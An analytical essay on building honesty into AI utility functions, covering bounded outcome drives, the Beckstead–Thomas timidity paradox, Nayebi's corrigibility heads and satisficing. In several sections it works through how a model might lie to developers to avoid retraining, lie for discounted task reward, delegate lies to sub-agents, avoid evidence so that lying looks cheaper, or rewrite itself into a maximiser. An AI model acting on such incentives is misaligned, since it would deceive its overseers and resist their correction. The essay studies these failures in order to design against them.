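Thornley and MacAskill acknowledge a related problem with instructions. An AI that cares only about human welfare, and is risk-averse about it, might refuse to do something that would almost certainly bring great benefits but would add a minute risk of a hellish future. The people instructing it may judge that risk well worth taking. The AI might even try to drive humanity extinct to rule out a worse fate. An AI that valued only safety research could similarly disobey any instruction that made the destruction of all such research noticeably more likely.

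Paying the AI can make it obey despite some increase in the risk of catastrophe. If an instruction multiplies that risk by *k*, and the AI gives itself a probability *q* of receiving and spending its payment if the catastrophe happens, then obeying multiplies the risk of an unmitigated catastrophe, one without that payment, by *k*(1 − *q*). The AI obeys as long as this is below 1. It therefore tolerates up to a doubling of the risk when *q* is 50%, and up to a tenfold increase when *q* is 90%. But if the initial risk was very low, an ordinary instruction might multiply it by 1,000, and the AI would then obey only if it were more than 99.9% sure of its payment.

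They therefore advise companies not to combine CARA with unconstrained welfare maximisation. Respect for rules, laws and human instructions should at least constrain any concern the AI has for welfare. They think CARA fits better with constrained instruction-following, because an AI with that goal would see a catastrophe as some egregious disobedience or violation of its own, and obeying is the best way to avoid that.

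That advice is sensible, but it doesn't fully protect honesty. An AI that treats its own future disobedience as an outcome to prevent may lie to avoid retraining, as may a model that tries to minimise its lifetime total of lies. Without a floor on how bad an outcome can count, its motive to tell that lie can be arbitrarily strong.

### What a floor costs

Suppose an accident that kills *d* people is worth

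V = −0.5(1 − e^(−*d*/20))

and that the best possible success is worth 0.5. The range is 1, so *h* = 2 satisfies the dominance condition with room to spare, and the model won't tell the false "no" whatever it thinks the fault could do.

This model assigns a value of −0.4966 to an accident that kills 100 people and −0.5000 to one that kills 100,000, a difference of only 0.0034 for a thousand times as many deaths. Preventing a single death when nobody else is at risk is worth 0.024, about seven times as much as reducing the toll from 100,000 to 100. The model would also take dangerous gambles, such as choosing a coin toss between no deaths and 100,000 deaths over 100 certain deaths.

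It is tempting to conclude that nobody should build such a drive. But the alternatives have serious problems too.

### Timid, reckless or intransitive

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) starts with someone on their deathbed who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to trade it for a ticket for ten years that works with probability 0.999. He then offers 100 years at 0.999², and each further offer multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Each trade looks excellent, but after 50,000 of them the person holds a ticket for 10^50,000 years that works with a probability below one in 10^21, and dies that night.

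The table adds two ways of valuing the tickets, one by expected years and one by a bounded curve, 1 − e^(−*y*/20) for *y* years.

| Trades accepted | Years | Probability | Expected years | Expected bounded utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.049 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 | 9.99 | 0.393 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.998 | 99.8 | 0.991 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.997 | 997 | 0.997 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 0.996 | 9,960 | 0.996 |
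| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | below 10^−21 | about 10^49,978 | below 10^−21 |

Someone who maximises expected years accepts every trade. Beckstead and Thomas call a theory *reckless* if it ranks any certain good below any chance, however tiny, of a large enough payoff. The bounded chooser stops after three trades, giving up 9,000 extra years to avoid a 0.1 percentage point drop in probability. Beckstead and Thomas call a theory *timid* if it allows a tiny loss of probability to outweigh an arbitrarily large improvement. The only other option is to deny transitivity, by holding that each ticket is better than the one before but the last is not better than the first. Such preferences would expose an AI to the money pumps that CARA avoids.

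The same choice arises for bad outcomes. A theory is negatively reckless if it ranks any certain amount of suffering as better than a minute chance of sufficiently more. It is negatively timid if it sometimes permits vastly more suffering in return for a slightly lower probability of any suffering. For an expected-utility maximiser, a ceiling on utility implies timidity and a floor implies negative timidity. An AI with the CARA curve is timid about gains and reckless about losses, which explains why it will cooperate in return for little and why it readily lies to prevent harm. The dominance condition requires timidity about both gains and losses. Beckstead and Thomas find negative timidity harder to accept than timidity about gains, because extra years of a bad life don't seem to get less bad as they accumulate.

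They give several arguments against timidity. In one, a raffle ticket offers a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. On a timid theory, this might be no worse than a 9.9% chance of saving any number of lives, however large. Changing the raffle so that a winning ticket saves 10,000 lives 99% of the time and 999 otherwise is clearly an improvement. Each further change multiplies the larger number by ten and reduces the smaller by one, which is another improvement. After 1,000 changes in total, the smaller number is zero, leaving a 9.9% chance of saving a vast number of lives. If every change was an improvement, the timid ranking was wrong.

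Another argument is that if the value of the whole world has a ceiling, great things that happened long ago in remote galaxies would make helping people in extreme poverty now count for less, because they leave less room for improvement. An AI with a bounded drive over the state of the whole world would have this problem, and so would one that thought the world was already close to its floor. A drive based only on the difference the AI makes would avoid this dependence on distant events, though Beckstead and Thomas note that this approach also faces objections.

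Recklessness has other drawbacks that affect honesty more directly. If a tiny chance of a large enough finite payoff beats any certain good, then the same chance of an infinite payoff must beat it too, as long as infinite is better than finite. Beckstead and Thomas call this infinity obsession. A reckless AI could treat any story about eternal bliss as a reason to lie if it couldn't rule the story out completely.

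### Fanaticism

Some philosophers accept recklessness. Hayden Wilkinson defends nearly the same view under the name "fanaticism", because he thinks rejecting it has worse implications. Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, states the view as the claim that for every good outcome, some tiny chance of an enormous good is better, and for every bad outcome, some tiny chance of extreme disaster is worse. On this view, the floor gives the model a wrong measure of what is at stake.

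Wilkinson's defence of fanaticism includes the Indology argument. It concerns someone who is choosing between a safe option and a long shot, and who doesn't know how much good or bad there was in the ancient Indus Valley, which the choice can't affect. Wilkinson argues that some ways of rejecting fanaticism would lead this person to choose one option while knowing that they would come to prefer the other, whatever research revealed about the Indus Valley. That looks irrational, since they could act now on the preference they know they would reach.

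A bounded expected-utility maximiser avoids this difficulty. An option's expected utility before the research is a weighted average of its expected utilities after each possible finding, so if one option would be better whatever the maximiser learned, that option is already better. The maximiser's choice may still depend on what happened in the Indus Valley, which is the same problem as in the argument about distant galaxies.

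But fanaticism fails a very similar test. Beckstead and Thomas describe two independent St Petersburg gambles, A and B, with prizes in units of utility. Both have infinite expected utility, but every possible prize is finite. Someone who holds B knows that whatever prize they win, they will want to exchange it for a ticket to A. Yet A is no better than B before the coin tosses. If it is irrational to hold a preference that any further information would overturn, this counts against the fanatic at least as much as against the critics. It weakens the claim that a bound is a mistake any careful thinker would correct, though it doesn't prove that value is bounded.

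### Is insensitivity to scale a defect in an AI's drive?

A moral theory should specify which outcomes are better and by how much, so one that treats 100,000 deaths as hardly worse than 100 is wrong. The function of a drive, by contrast, is to move the AI to act. A model could believe that 100,000 deaths are a thousand times worse than 100, report that accurately, and leave the decision to people whose concern is proportional to the harm, while its own motive to intervene stays limited. Similarly, we don't usually want an auditor's honesty to depend on how much money is at stake. Beckstead and Thomas direct their arguments mainly at theories of value, and don't commit to the view that we should always choose the best prospect. Thornley and MacAskill explicitly say that an AI's attitudes to risk need not seem sensible to us.

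This answer is convincing for the choice between lying and telling the truth, but the model also uses the same drive to choose among honest actions. Suppose it can try to prevent only one of two accidents, with a 51% chance of preventing one that would kill 100 people or a 50% chance of preventing one that would kill 100,000. With the curve above, the first option is worth 0.253 and the second 0.250, so the model tries to save the 100. Neither option involves lying, so *h* doesn't correct the mistake. This insensitivity to scale is a defect in a model that allocates ambulances or decides which software flaw to repair first.

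One can also object that the dominance condition rules out even lies that ought to be told. If a false "no" were the only way to save 100,000 people, many would think the model wrong to answer truthfully. But the model can often refuse to answer, or say that the check was passed and explain the fault it suspects. It also can't easily tell a real emergency from a story invented to make it lie. These are good reasons to accept the condition, though they don't fully answer the objection.

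Developers can choose where the drive is insensitive to scale. The dominance condition limits the range but not the shape of the curve, so the drive could reach its floor only at the death of everyone alive, about 8 billion people. A drive proportional to deaths would then be sensitive to scale throughout, but an accident that killed 100 people would count for about six billionths of a unit, too little to motivate anything. A model with a logarithmic curve between the same endpoints would value the accidents that killed 100 and 100,000 people at −0.10 and −0.25. It would save the 100,000 in the previous example and refuse the coin toss that the exponential model accepted. But it would narrowly prefer an even chance that everyone dies (−0.250) to 100,000 certain deaths (−0.252).

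A limit on one kind of outcome also may not carry over to others. In the Gemma models that Dhoot and colleagues trained, risk aversion about money transferred strongly to choices about computing time and more weakly to choices about lives saved. A model like that may stay more sensitive to the number of lives at stake, which is useful when it allocates ambulances. But V may then fall without limit as more lives are lost, which would make V unbounded as a whole, however tightly training has limited the model's interest in money.

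## Does the bound hold over many decisions and uncertain statements?

In the examples so far, the model gives one answer and knows whether it is true. A deployed model might answer hundreds of questions over a project lasting weeks and be only fairly sure of most of its answers. Both differences can weaken the protection a bound provides.

### A ceiling on each step

Suppose the project has no fixed end, and each step of successful work is worth up to *c* to the outcome drive. A model that plans ahead adds these values up, giving less weight to later ones. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, is how much a reward one step later counts compared with the same reward now. With γ = 0.9, a unit of value counts as 0.9 if it arrives one step from now and 0.81 if it arrives two steps from now. The whole sequence can be worth at most

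*c* + *c*γ + *c*γ² + … = *c*/(1 − γ)

With *c* = 1 and γ = 0.9, that is 10. No single step can outweigh *h* = 2, but one false "yes" about the safety check could gain 10 if it turned failure into success at this step and every later one. Success at just this step and the next two would be enough to outweigh *h*, since 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71.

| Discount factor (γ) | Most the sequence can be worth (*c* = 1) | The model lies if the probability shift exceeds (*h* = 2) |
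|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | never |
| 0.9 | 10 | 20% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 2% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.2% |

An evaluator who asked only questions that each affected a single step would find perfect honesty in every row. The dominance condition therefore has to use the range of the total, so *h* must exceed *c*/(1 − γ). If γ is 1 and the work never ends, the total has no limit and no finite *h* is enough.

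### Capping the total or raising *h*

Developers could raise *h* above 10 or shrink the value of each step to a tenth. For a model that always picks the better option, these changes are equivalent, because only the ratio of *h* to the outcome drive matters. Both rely on knowing γ. If developers set *h* at 20 because they expect γ to be 0.9, but the trained model plans with a γ of 0.99, a lie can gain 100, which outweighs *h*.

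A cap on the total avoids this problem. Let *S* be the discounted sum of the steps' values, and let V = 1 − e^(−*S*/10). The range of V is 1 for every γ, so *h* = 2 satisfies the dominance condition however far ahead the model plans. However, the model's motive to work weakens as it succeeds. The first unit of *S* adds 0.095 to V, but once *S* has reached 30, another unit adds less than 0.005. The cap must also cover all of the model's conversations together, just as a single cap had to cover all of its projects.

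Raising *h* also helps when the model's comparisons are noisy. With *c* = 1, *h* = 2 and noise of standard deviation 1, the chance of a lie about a very valuable project was 3%, as given earlier. Over 100 such checks with independent noise, the chance of at least one lie is 95%. A cap on the total doesn't reduce this risk, but raising *h* to 5 cuts the chance to about one in 20,000.

Shrinking the outcome drive is a worse way to get the same ratio, because the noise also affects choices among honest actions. If good work is worth 1 more than bad work, the noisy model chooses good work 84% of the time. If developers divide that difference by 10, the model chooses good work only 54% of the time. The safest combination is a cap on the total and an *h* well above the cap.

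### Minimising lies and not lying

So far *h* has applied only to the lie the model is about to tell. A model that instead minimises its lifetime total of lies may lie now to avoid retraining, and this motive gets stronger the further ahead the model plans.

Suppose such a model expects that retraining by its developers will make it tell one lie at every later step. With *h* = 2 and γ = 0.9, those lies would count for 2 × 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 18. Lying to the developers today counts for 2, so the model lies if doing so lowers the chance of the retraining by more than one ninth.

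Raising *h* doesn't help. If the retraining would lead to a lie in a fraction *f* of later steps, and a lie now lowers its chance by δ, the model lies when

*h* < δ · *f* · *h* · γ/(1 − γ)

and *h* cancels. The more this model cares about honesty, the more it cares about both sides of the comparison. With γ = 0.99, even retraining that led to a lie in one step out of 20 would be a reason to lie now if the lie lowered its chance by a little over 20%.

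A model that puts *h* only on its present lie has no such motive from its honesty drive. It would tell the developers the truth and then let them make it less honest. This leaves the model's future honesty to the developers' judgement, which some people will see as a weakness. The alternative is a model that deceives its developers whenever it believes its own values are better than the ones they would give it. If the model also cares about its future honesty as an outcome, that concern belongs in V, under the cap.

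### Nayebi's five heads

The most developed attempt to put truthfulness above a bounded reward is part of a theory of corrigibility, which is an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. The theory, presented in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025), starts from a game in which an assistant decides whether to take an action. It can act at once and disable its off switch, wait for a human to approve, or shut itself off. It also sends the human a message. Neither sees the full state of the world, but each has some private observations.

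In slides from January 2026, Nayebi criticises earlier proposals that attach a finite penalty to deceiving people or blocking shutdown, because an unbounded task reward can outweigh any finite penalty. Nayebi instead bounds the task reward and ranks four safety components, or "heads", above it. Each head scores one aspect of what happened, and a weight α sets how much that head counts. The table shows example weights.

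| Head | What it scores | Values | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| U₁, deference | waiting for approval, as opposed to acting or shutting itself off | −1 or 1 | 7 |
| U₂, switch access | leaving the chance that the off switch works unchanged | −1 to 0 | 5 |
| U₃, truthfulness | whether every sentence in the message is true | −1 or 1 | 4 |
| U₄, low impact | leaving other goals about as achievable as if it had done nothing | −1 to 0 | 3 |
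| U₅, task reward | how well the task turns out | −*B* to *B* | 1 |

The assistant maximises the weighted sum of the heads. Nayebi's first theorem concerns a single round and requires the weights to fall from α₁ to α₅ with these gaps:

- α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + *B*α₅
- α₃ > α₄/2 + *B*α₅
- α₄ > (2*B*/|*c*ₘᵢₙ|)α₅

Here *c*ₘᵢₙ is the mildest non-zero penalty that the low-impact head can give. With *B* = 1 and *c*ₘᵢₙ = −1, the example weights pass, since 7 > 6.5, 4 > 2.5 and 3 > 2.

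The condition on α₃ is another form of the dominance condition. A falsehood moves U₃ from 1 to −1, which lowers total utility by 2α₃ = 8. It can gain at most α₄ + 2*B*α₅ = 5 from the two heads below. So *h* is 8 and *R* is 5. Nayebi calls the difference of 3 a margin and writes it as Δ₂. The margins for deference and low impact, Δ₁ and Δ₃, are both 1.

The weights don't give the heads a strict order of priority, although Nayebi describes them as lexicographic. In the example, the worst score for switch access lowers the total by 5 and a falsehood lowers it by 8, so truthfulness outweighs the head above it. The theorem holds without a strict order because waiting for approval already leaves the switch intact. The five heads add up to one ordinary utility function, so the protection comes from the bound on U₅ and the gaps between the weights.

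Training won't reproduce the heads exactly, so a second theorem allows for error. Let ε be the amount by which the assistant's policy falls short of the best one, plus four times the largest error in its learned utility. The chance of a falsehood is at most ε/Δ₂. If the policy falls short by 0.05 and the largest error is 0.01, ε is 0.09 and the chance of a falsehood is at most 3%. The chance of any failure, including acting without approval and having too much impact, is at most 21%.

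The theorem limits the largest error across all possible histories, whereas the paper's abstract refers to mean-squared error, which is an average. A truthfulness head could be accurate on average and still give a high score to the rare falsehood that earns the most reward, and a model searching for reward would have an incentive to find it.

### Many rounds

Nayebi's third theorem extends the guarantee to many rounds, with the assistant maximising the discounted sum of all five heads. It adds the condition that each margin must exceed

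2*B*ₘₐₓγ/(1 − γ), where *B*ₘₐₓ = α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + *B*α₅

The condition comes from a proof that replaces one bad move with a good one and bounds how much this could reduce later scores. In the worst case, every later round drops from the highest possible score to the lowest, a difference of 2*B*ₘₐₓ. Those later rounds have a total weight of γ/(1 − γ).

Nayebi states the theorem without an explicit limit on γ, but the condition implies one. For the example weights, *B*ₘₐₓ is 20 and the smallest margin is 1. The condition is therefore 40γ/(1 − γ) < 1, so γ must be below 1/41.

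Other weights do only slightly better. The low-impact margin is at most α₄ − 2*B*α₅, so α₄ and the three larger weights are all greater than Δ, where Δ is the smallest margin. That makes *B*ₘₐₓ greater than 4Δ, and the condition then requires 8γ/(1 − γ) < 1, or γ < 1/9. The deference margin, 2α₁ − 2α₃ − α₄ − 2*B*α₅, tightens this further because it can reach Δ only if α₁ is greater than 2Δ. *B*ₘₐₓ is then greater than 5Δ, and γ must be below 1/11 whatever weights the developer picks. A reward two steps away would count for less than 1% of the same reward now, so the theorem covers only agents that hardly plan ahead.

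The proof in the longer version of Nayebi's paper gives a more generous limit, with all the margins large enough at once for γ below 1/3 when *c*ₘᵢₙ = −1, but it seems to reach this by considering one weight at a time. If γ is below 1/2, raising α₁ does increase the deference margin faster than the required amount. But it also raises the amount that the other two margins must exceed, without raising those margins. For larger γ, the proof suggests clipping rewards. Clipping the task reward wouldn't be enough, since the limit of 1/11 holds however small *B* is. In the example, the safety heads account for 19 of the 20 units in *B*ₘₐₓ. The version that Nayebi published in workshop proceedings in February 2026 keeps the same condition and refers readers to the longer version for the proofs.

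A small γ loosens the theorem's bound on the total chance of failure. The bound multiplies the error by 1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² and so on, with one term for each round. At γ = 1/50, which the example weights allow, the multiplier for three rounds is 2,551, and the small margins increase it by a further factor of about 11. The bound is informative only if the combined error is below about one in 29,000. Nayebi's summary for the forum LessWrong, *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees*, describes the failure probability as growing linearly. The bound is linear in the error, but the multiplier grows exponentially with the number of rounds.

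Failing the condition doesn't prove that an agent would lie, because the worst case may never happen. But the example weights allow lies at γ = 0.9. A falsehood carries a penalty of 8, but if it moved the task reward from −1 to 1 in this round and every later one, it would gain 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20. The discounted sum also includes the truthfulness head, so the assistant has the same motive as the lifetime lie minimiser. Preventing one falsehood in each later round would add 72.

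In the comments on the LessWrong summary, Nayebi responds to a related worry by saying that the four safety heads are local, one-step tests, and that only the task reward, which ranks below them, counts future steps. This design is better than the sum in the theorem because it removes the motive to lie now to avoid lying later. It doesn't remove the motive to lie for task reward, because a large enough task reward can still outweigh honesty when the weight on honesty is finite.

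Reducing α₅ to 0.1 would fix this. The long-run task reward would then have a range of 2, which is less than the margins of 3, 5 and 3 units between deference, truthfulness and low impact, respectively, and the most the other safety heads could gain. This in effect caps the total, and like other such caps, it would fail if γ were higher than expected. A commenter in the same discussion accepts the formal design but points out that someone still has to build an AI that is short-sighted about only those four heads.

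### Delegated lies and audits

A model that puts *h* only on its own lies might get another AI to lie for it. Nayebi's multi-round theorem deals with this by requiring every sub-agent the assistant creates to inherit the same five heads. The kind of honesty drive discussed here would also count telling another AI to lie as an act meant to mislead. It would be less effective if the model merely chose a sub-agent it knew to be careless with the truth, which is a good reason to require inheritance as well.

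If someone tampers with an agent, developers may no longer know its values. Nayebi proves that no program can decide, for every possible agent, whether it will ever misbehave, because such a program would also solve the halting problem (deciding whether an arbitrary computer program ever stops). Checking a fixed number of steps is more feasible. Nayebi's method is to run the agent many times and pass it if the estimated frequency of violations is below a quarter. That works for agents that always or never misbehave, but an agent that lied in a tenth of its runs would pass too. An auditor would need about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing a lie that occurs once in 10,000 runs.

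### Truth, sincerity and candour

Nayebi's truthfulness head gives 1 if every sentence is true of the actual state and of what the assistant has observed, and −1 otherwise. The honesty drive instead counts against lies and attempts to mislead. A statement is true if it matches the world, and sincere if it matches what the speaker believes. A speaker is candid if they volunteer what the listener would want to know.

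Suppose the manager asks about the safety check again. The model has found no record of it and believes nobody ran it, but an engineer ran it last night and hasn't yet filed the result.

| Reply | True | Sincere | Candid | U₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Nobody ran the check." | no | yes | yes | −1 |
| "Somebody ran the check." | yes | no | no | 1 |
| "I found no record of a check." | yes | yes | yes | 1 |
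| "The project has an approved safety plan." | yes | yes | no | 1 |
| (no message) | – | – | no | 1 |

The head penalises an honest mistake and gives full marks to a lie that happens to be true. It also gives full marks to silence, since a message with no sentences contains no false ones. A model maximising the expected score would still avoid statements it believes are false, so it would rarely tell the lie in the second row. But no statement can score better than silence, so only the task reward gives the model a reason to speak.

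Nayebi acknowledges part of this, explaining in the 2026 version that U₃ tests statements against the environment of the game, not for truth in general. Nayebi leaves true but misleading statements to the low-impact head, which blocks them when they lead towards irreversible outcomes. That would block a misleading answer that caused an accident, but not necessarily one that got the model's user an undeserved bonus.

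The hidden state also causes a problem for the first theorem, under which the best assistant never says anything false. The proof replaces each false sentence with a true one or with silence, but an assistant that can't see the state doesn't know which of its sentences to replace. Suppose it is 99% sure that the check was run. With the example weights, saying so carries an expected penalty of 8 × 0.01 = 0.08 compared with silence. Suppose also that the statement has no side effects and persuades the human to approve an action worth 1 instead of shutting the assistant down for 0. The assistant then does better by making the statement, even though it will be false 1% of the time. It could sometimes avoid the risk by reporting only its evidence, but the human might find that less persuasive.

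It would be odd to call this assistant dishonest. A sincerity head would score how well the model's statement matched its belief, including its confidence. It would give the assistant full marks for saying "I'm about 99% sure that somebody ran it", whether or not anybody had. But people can check a statement against the world more easily than against a model's beliefs. In the longer version of the paper, Nayebi suggests measuring the truthfulness head by factual accuracy, using tests such as TruthfulQA. This is practical, but it measures truth rather than sincerity. Neither kind of head rewards candour, which requires a reason to speak as well as a penalty for speaking falsely.

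### Putting honesty strictly first

If honesty had strict lexicographic priority and outcomes only broke ties, no total outcome value, however large, would justify a lie. This is attractive for a model that plans far ahead, because developers would need neither a ceiling on outcomes nor an estimate of γ.

Giving strict priority to avoiding falsehood causes problems when the model is uncertain. Suppose it has seen a signed record and is 99.99% sure that somebody ran the check. Answering "yes" carries a 0.01% chance of saying something false, and saying nothing carries none, so the model says nothing, however useful the answer would be. If silence could also mislead the manager, the model picks the reply least likely to mislead, even if the difference is one in a billion and the other reply would be far more helpful. The outcome drive affects only exact ties, which almost never happen. The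 commenter on Nayebi's summary likewise argues that any lexicographic agent will in practice ignore its lower priorities unless it is certain about everything relevant to its first.

Combining strict priority with the aim of minimising lifetime falsehoods is worse still. A model that shuts itself down makes no more false statements, so this aim would favour shutting down at the first opportunity.

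This problem also arises for absolutist moral theories, which forbid acts such as killing an innocent person whatever the consequences. Smith and Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, imagine a skier about to cause an avalanche that will kill ten people. The only way to save them is to shoot the skier, but nobody knows whether he means to cause the avalanche. An absolutist theory forbids shooting him if he is innocent, but it needs a further rule for when he only might be innocent.

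Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, argues that every such rule leads to problems. A prohibition that applies only when we are certain of a violation is irrelevant, because we are almost never certain, and one that applies whenever there is any chance of a violation is absurdly demanding. A threshold between these extremes can permit each of two acts while forbidding the pair. For example, suppose a model may take up to a 1% risk of saying something false. It may then make either of two independent statements that each have a 0.6% chance of being false, but not both, because the chance that at least one is false is about 1.2%.

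Several philosophers have defended thresholds anyway, arguing that absolutist theories can give enough guidance if we ignore sufficiently small chances of violating a duty. Barrington lists their works in *Deontological decision theory* (2022). One of them is Aboodi, Borer and Enoch's *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith* (2008). It appeals to individualism, the idea that a moral constraint protects people one at a time, so we shouldn't simply add up risks to different people. Individualism is less help for a model whose statements all go to the same manager.

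The paradox matters less for honesty than for killing, as long as honesty means sincerity. A report with 100 statements that each have a 0.6% chance of being false has a 45% chance of containing at least one error. We don't think its writer has lied, or that making all the statements together is worse than the sum of making each one. A candid writer might add that some of the statements are probably wrong.

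### How much doubt should excuse a statement?

Sincerity doesn't remove all uncertainty. A model may not know how a listener will take an ambiguous phrase, or whether its own reason for choosing that phrase was to mislead. With a finite *h*, a statement that has a chance *q* of counting as a lie costs *qh*. The dominance condition covers only the case of *q* = 1. For an uncertain case, the model is sure to refrain only if *qh* > *R*, which means

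*q* > *R*/*h*

With *R* = 1 and *h* = 2, the threshold is 50%. If the model thinks there is a 40% chance that "the checks are in order" counts as a lie, saying it carries an expected penalty of 0.8, and a gain above 0.8 will justify it. Raising *h* to 100 would lower the threshold to 1%. As *h*/*R* grows without limit, the threshold approaches zero and the model comes close to saying nothing, as it would under strict priority. So developers have to check that *h* exceeds *R* and also choose how cautious the model should be.

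A high ratio limits the model less than it might seem to, because the model can usually find something plain to say. "I found no record of a check" carries almost no risk of misleading anyone, so a cautious model can still answer. The ratio becomes a hindrance when any wording could mislead, as when a summary has to leave out most of the detail.

Less obviously, a low ratio rewards ignorance. If the model opens the log and finds that nobody ran the check, a false "yes" carries the full penalty of 2. If it leaves the log closed and estimates a 40% chance that nobody ran the check, the expected penalty for the same answer seems to be 0.8. If the model's motivation favors the project going ahead, it would do better not to look. Developers can prevent this by treating a flat "yes" from a model that is only 60% sure as a lie about its confidence. That lie is definite, so the full penalty *h* applies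 whatever the log contains.

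## Do satisficing and limited optimisation protect honesty?

In every example so far, the model picks the option with the highest total utility, and the remedies change what goes into that total. A developer could instead change how the model picks, so that it stops short of the best option it can find. One way is satisficing, the economist Herbert Simon's term for settling for an option that reaches a target, called the aspiration level. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi, 2026) gives the example of someone who stops looking for an apartment once they find one that is good enough.

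A model that accepts a good enough result has less incentive to lie for a better one. How much this protects honesty depends on what the threshold for "good enough" applies to and where honesty enters the decision rule.

### Three versions of satisficing

Suppose the manager's project is worth 10 if it goes ahead and 0 if it doesn't, and the model can think of four replies to the question about the safety check.

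| Reply | Honest | Chance that the project goes ahead | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Nobody ran the check." | yes | 60% | 6 |
| "Nobody ran it, but I can run it tonight." | yes | 66% | 6.6 |
| "Yes, somebody ran it." | no | 70% | 7 |
| "Yes", with a forged record | no | 80% | 8 |

One version of satisficing caps utility at a target, say 5, and maximises the expected value of min(V, 5). This is a hard cap on a bounded utility function, so the dominance condition applies unchanged. The four replies are now worth 3, 3.3, 3.5 and 4. Without an honesty drive, the model would still forge the record, because forging makes success more likely.

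Another version sets the target on expected utility, so that every option with an expected value of at least 5 is equally acceptable. All four replies meet this target. The model therefore has no reason either to forge the record or to avoid forging it, and a further rule has to break the tie.

In the version of satisficing closest to everyday usage, an agent accepts the first adequate option it finds. *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret* (Tamatsukuri and Takahashi, 2018) formalises this for an agent that chooses repeatedly among actions with unknown chances of success. The agent tries actions at random until the average reward of one exceeds the aspiration level, then keeps choosing that action. Under this rule, a model's honesty depends on the order in which it considers its options. It never gets as far as the forged record if it considers the plain truth first, but it says "yes"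 if training has made that the first reply it considers.

### Honesty before or after the target

A developer who wants honesty from a satisficer therefore has to add it, and could do so in at least two ways. The model could find the replies that reach the target and prefer an honest one among them, or it could discard dishonest replies first and then look for one that reaches the target. The two rules give the same answers when the target is low.

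| Target | Replies that reach it | Target first, then honesty | Honesty first, then target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | all four | honest | honest |
| 6.5 | the offer and both lies | makes the offer | makes the offer |
| 6.8 | both lies | lies | honest, misses the target |
| 7.5 | the forged record | forges the record | honest, misses the target |
| 9 | none | depends on what it does after failing | honest, misses the target |

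An evaluator could not tell the two models apart by setting only targets that an honest reply could reach. With a target of 9, the model that puts the target first also needs a rule for what to do when it can't reach it. The model forges the record if that rule is to get as close as possible, but stays honest if the rule is to report that the target is out of reach.

Putting honesty first looks like strict lexicographic priority, which can lead an uncertain model to say nothing. A filter mostly avoids this problem if it removes only replies that the model believes are false or misleading, or that overstate its confidence. Several replies usually pass such a filter, and the model can use the outcome target to choose among them.

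A developer might also include the honesty drive in the target by requiring V − *h*·L to reach 5. With *h* = 2, the plain truth scores 6, the offer 6.6, the false "yes" 5 and the forged record 6. A maximiser would make the offer. A satisficer would accept any of the four replies, including the two lies, because satisficing relaxes the honesty drive along with the outcome drive.

To exclude every possible lie, the target must be higher than *M* − *h*, the ceiling minus the weight of one lie, because no lie can score more than that. Here *M* − *h* is 8, and no honest reply scores that high. If the dominance condition holds, *M* − *h* is below the floor, so any target at or above the floor rules out lying. This kind of satisficer is therefore as well protected as a maximiser when the dominance condition holds, and less well protected when it fails.

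### Targets that are too high

Raising the target far enough turns a satisficer back into an optimiser. Tamatsukuri and Takahashi point out that if the target lies between the values of the best and second-best actions, only the best action is adequate. In the example, the forgery has the highest value, so it is the only adequate action for any target between 7 and 8.

They also study a rule called risk-sensitive satisficing, which makes an agent's attitude to risk depend on whether it has met its target. If the agent has tried an action *n* times with an average reward of *E*, and the target is *R*, the action's score is

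*n*(*E* − *R*)

and the agent picks the highest score. (In this formula *R* is the target, not the range.) When an action beats the target, a long record raises its score, so the agent sticks with what it knows. When every action falls short, a long record lowers the score, and the agent turns to actions it has hardly tried.

Suppose an agent has used an honest method 20 times with a success rate of 0.6, and has lied once without success. With a target of 0.5, the honest method scores 20 × 0.1 = 2 and lying scores −0.5. With a target of 0.7, the honest method scores −2 and lying scores −0.7, so the agent lies again even though its only lie failed. Shinriki and colleagues found that exploration under this rule never settles when the target is unattainable, and that adjusting the target in light of the evidence reduced the agent's losses. They note a similar pattern in animals, which tend to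 prefer variable food sources when their expected intake would not meet their needs. Nobody has shown that language models follow this formula, but even without it, an agent that keeps missing its target by honest means plausibly has a reason to try something else.

Higher stakes can make a fixed target easier or harder to reach honestly. If the project were worth 1,000, telling the plain truth would have an expected value of 600, far above a target of 5. But suppose the offer to run the check, worth 6.6, also left a 1% chance of an accident that only a lie would prevent. If the accident caused a loss of more than 160 units, the offer's expected value would fall below 5, and a model that put the target first would lie.

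The obvious remedy is to let the model leave a task unfinished. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) gave language-model agents the option of quitting. A prompt that only offered this option raised their safety scores by an average of 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 3, while one that also emphasised safety raised them by 0.40. GPT-4o's score rose from 0.894 to 1.866, and Claude 4 Sonnet's rose by 1.215 with a loss of only 0.015 in helpfulness. The experiment measured safety rather than honesty, but the difference between the prompts suggests that permission to stop does little unless the model is also told what should take precedence over finishing.

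### Would a satisficer become a maximiser?

*Satisficers want to become maximisers* (Armstrong, 2011) argues that a satisficer may not remain one. Armstrong imagines an AI that can modify itself, values paperclips linearly and has a target of 9. Once it is 90% sure that it has made ten paperclips, its expected utility is 9 and it is content. Until then it needs a plan. A maximiser always takes the decision with the highest expected utility, whereas a satisficer sometimes takes another, so

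E[V | a maximiser of V exists] ≥ E[V | a satisficer of V exists]

Becoming a maximiser is therefore at least as good a way to reach 9 as anything the AI could do as a satisficer. If the alternative is a complicated strategy and rewriting itself is easy, the AI may as well rewrite itself and let the maximiser find the strategy. Armstrong concludes that we should assume satisficers are as likely as maximisers to be dangerous, unless their designers have programmed very good rules against becoming maximisers.

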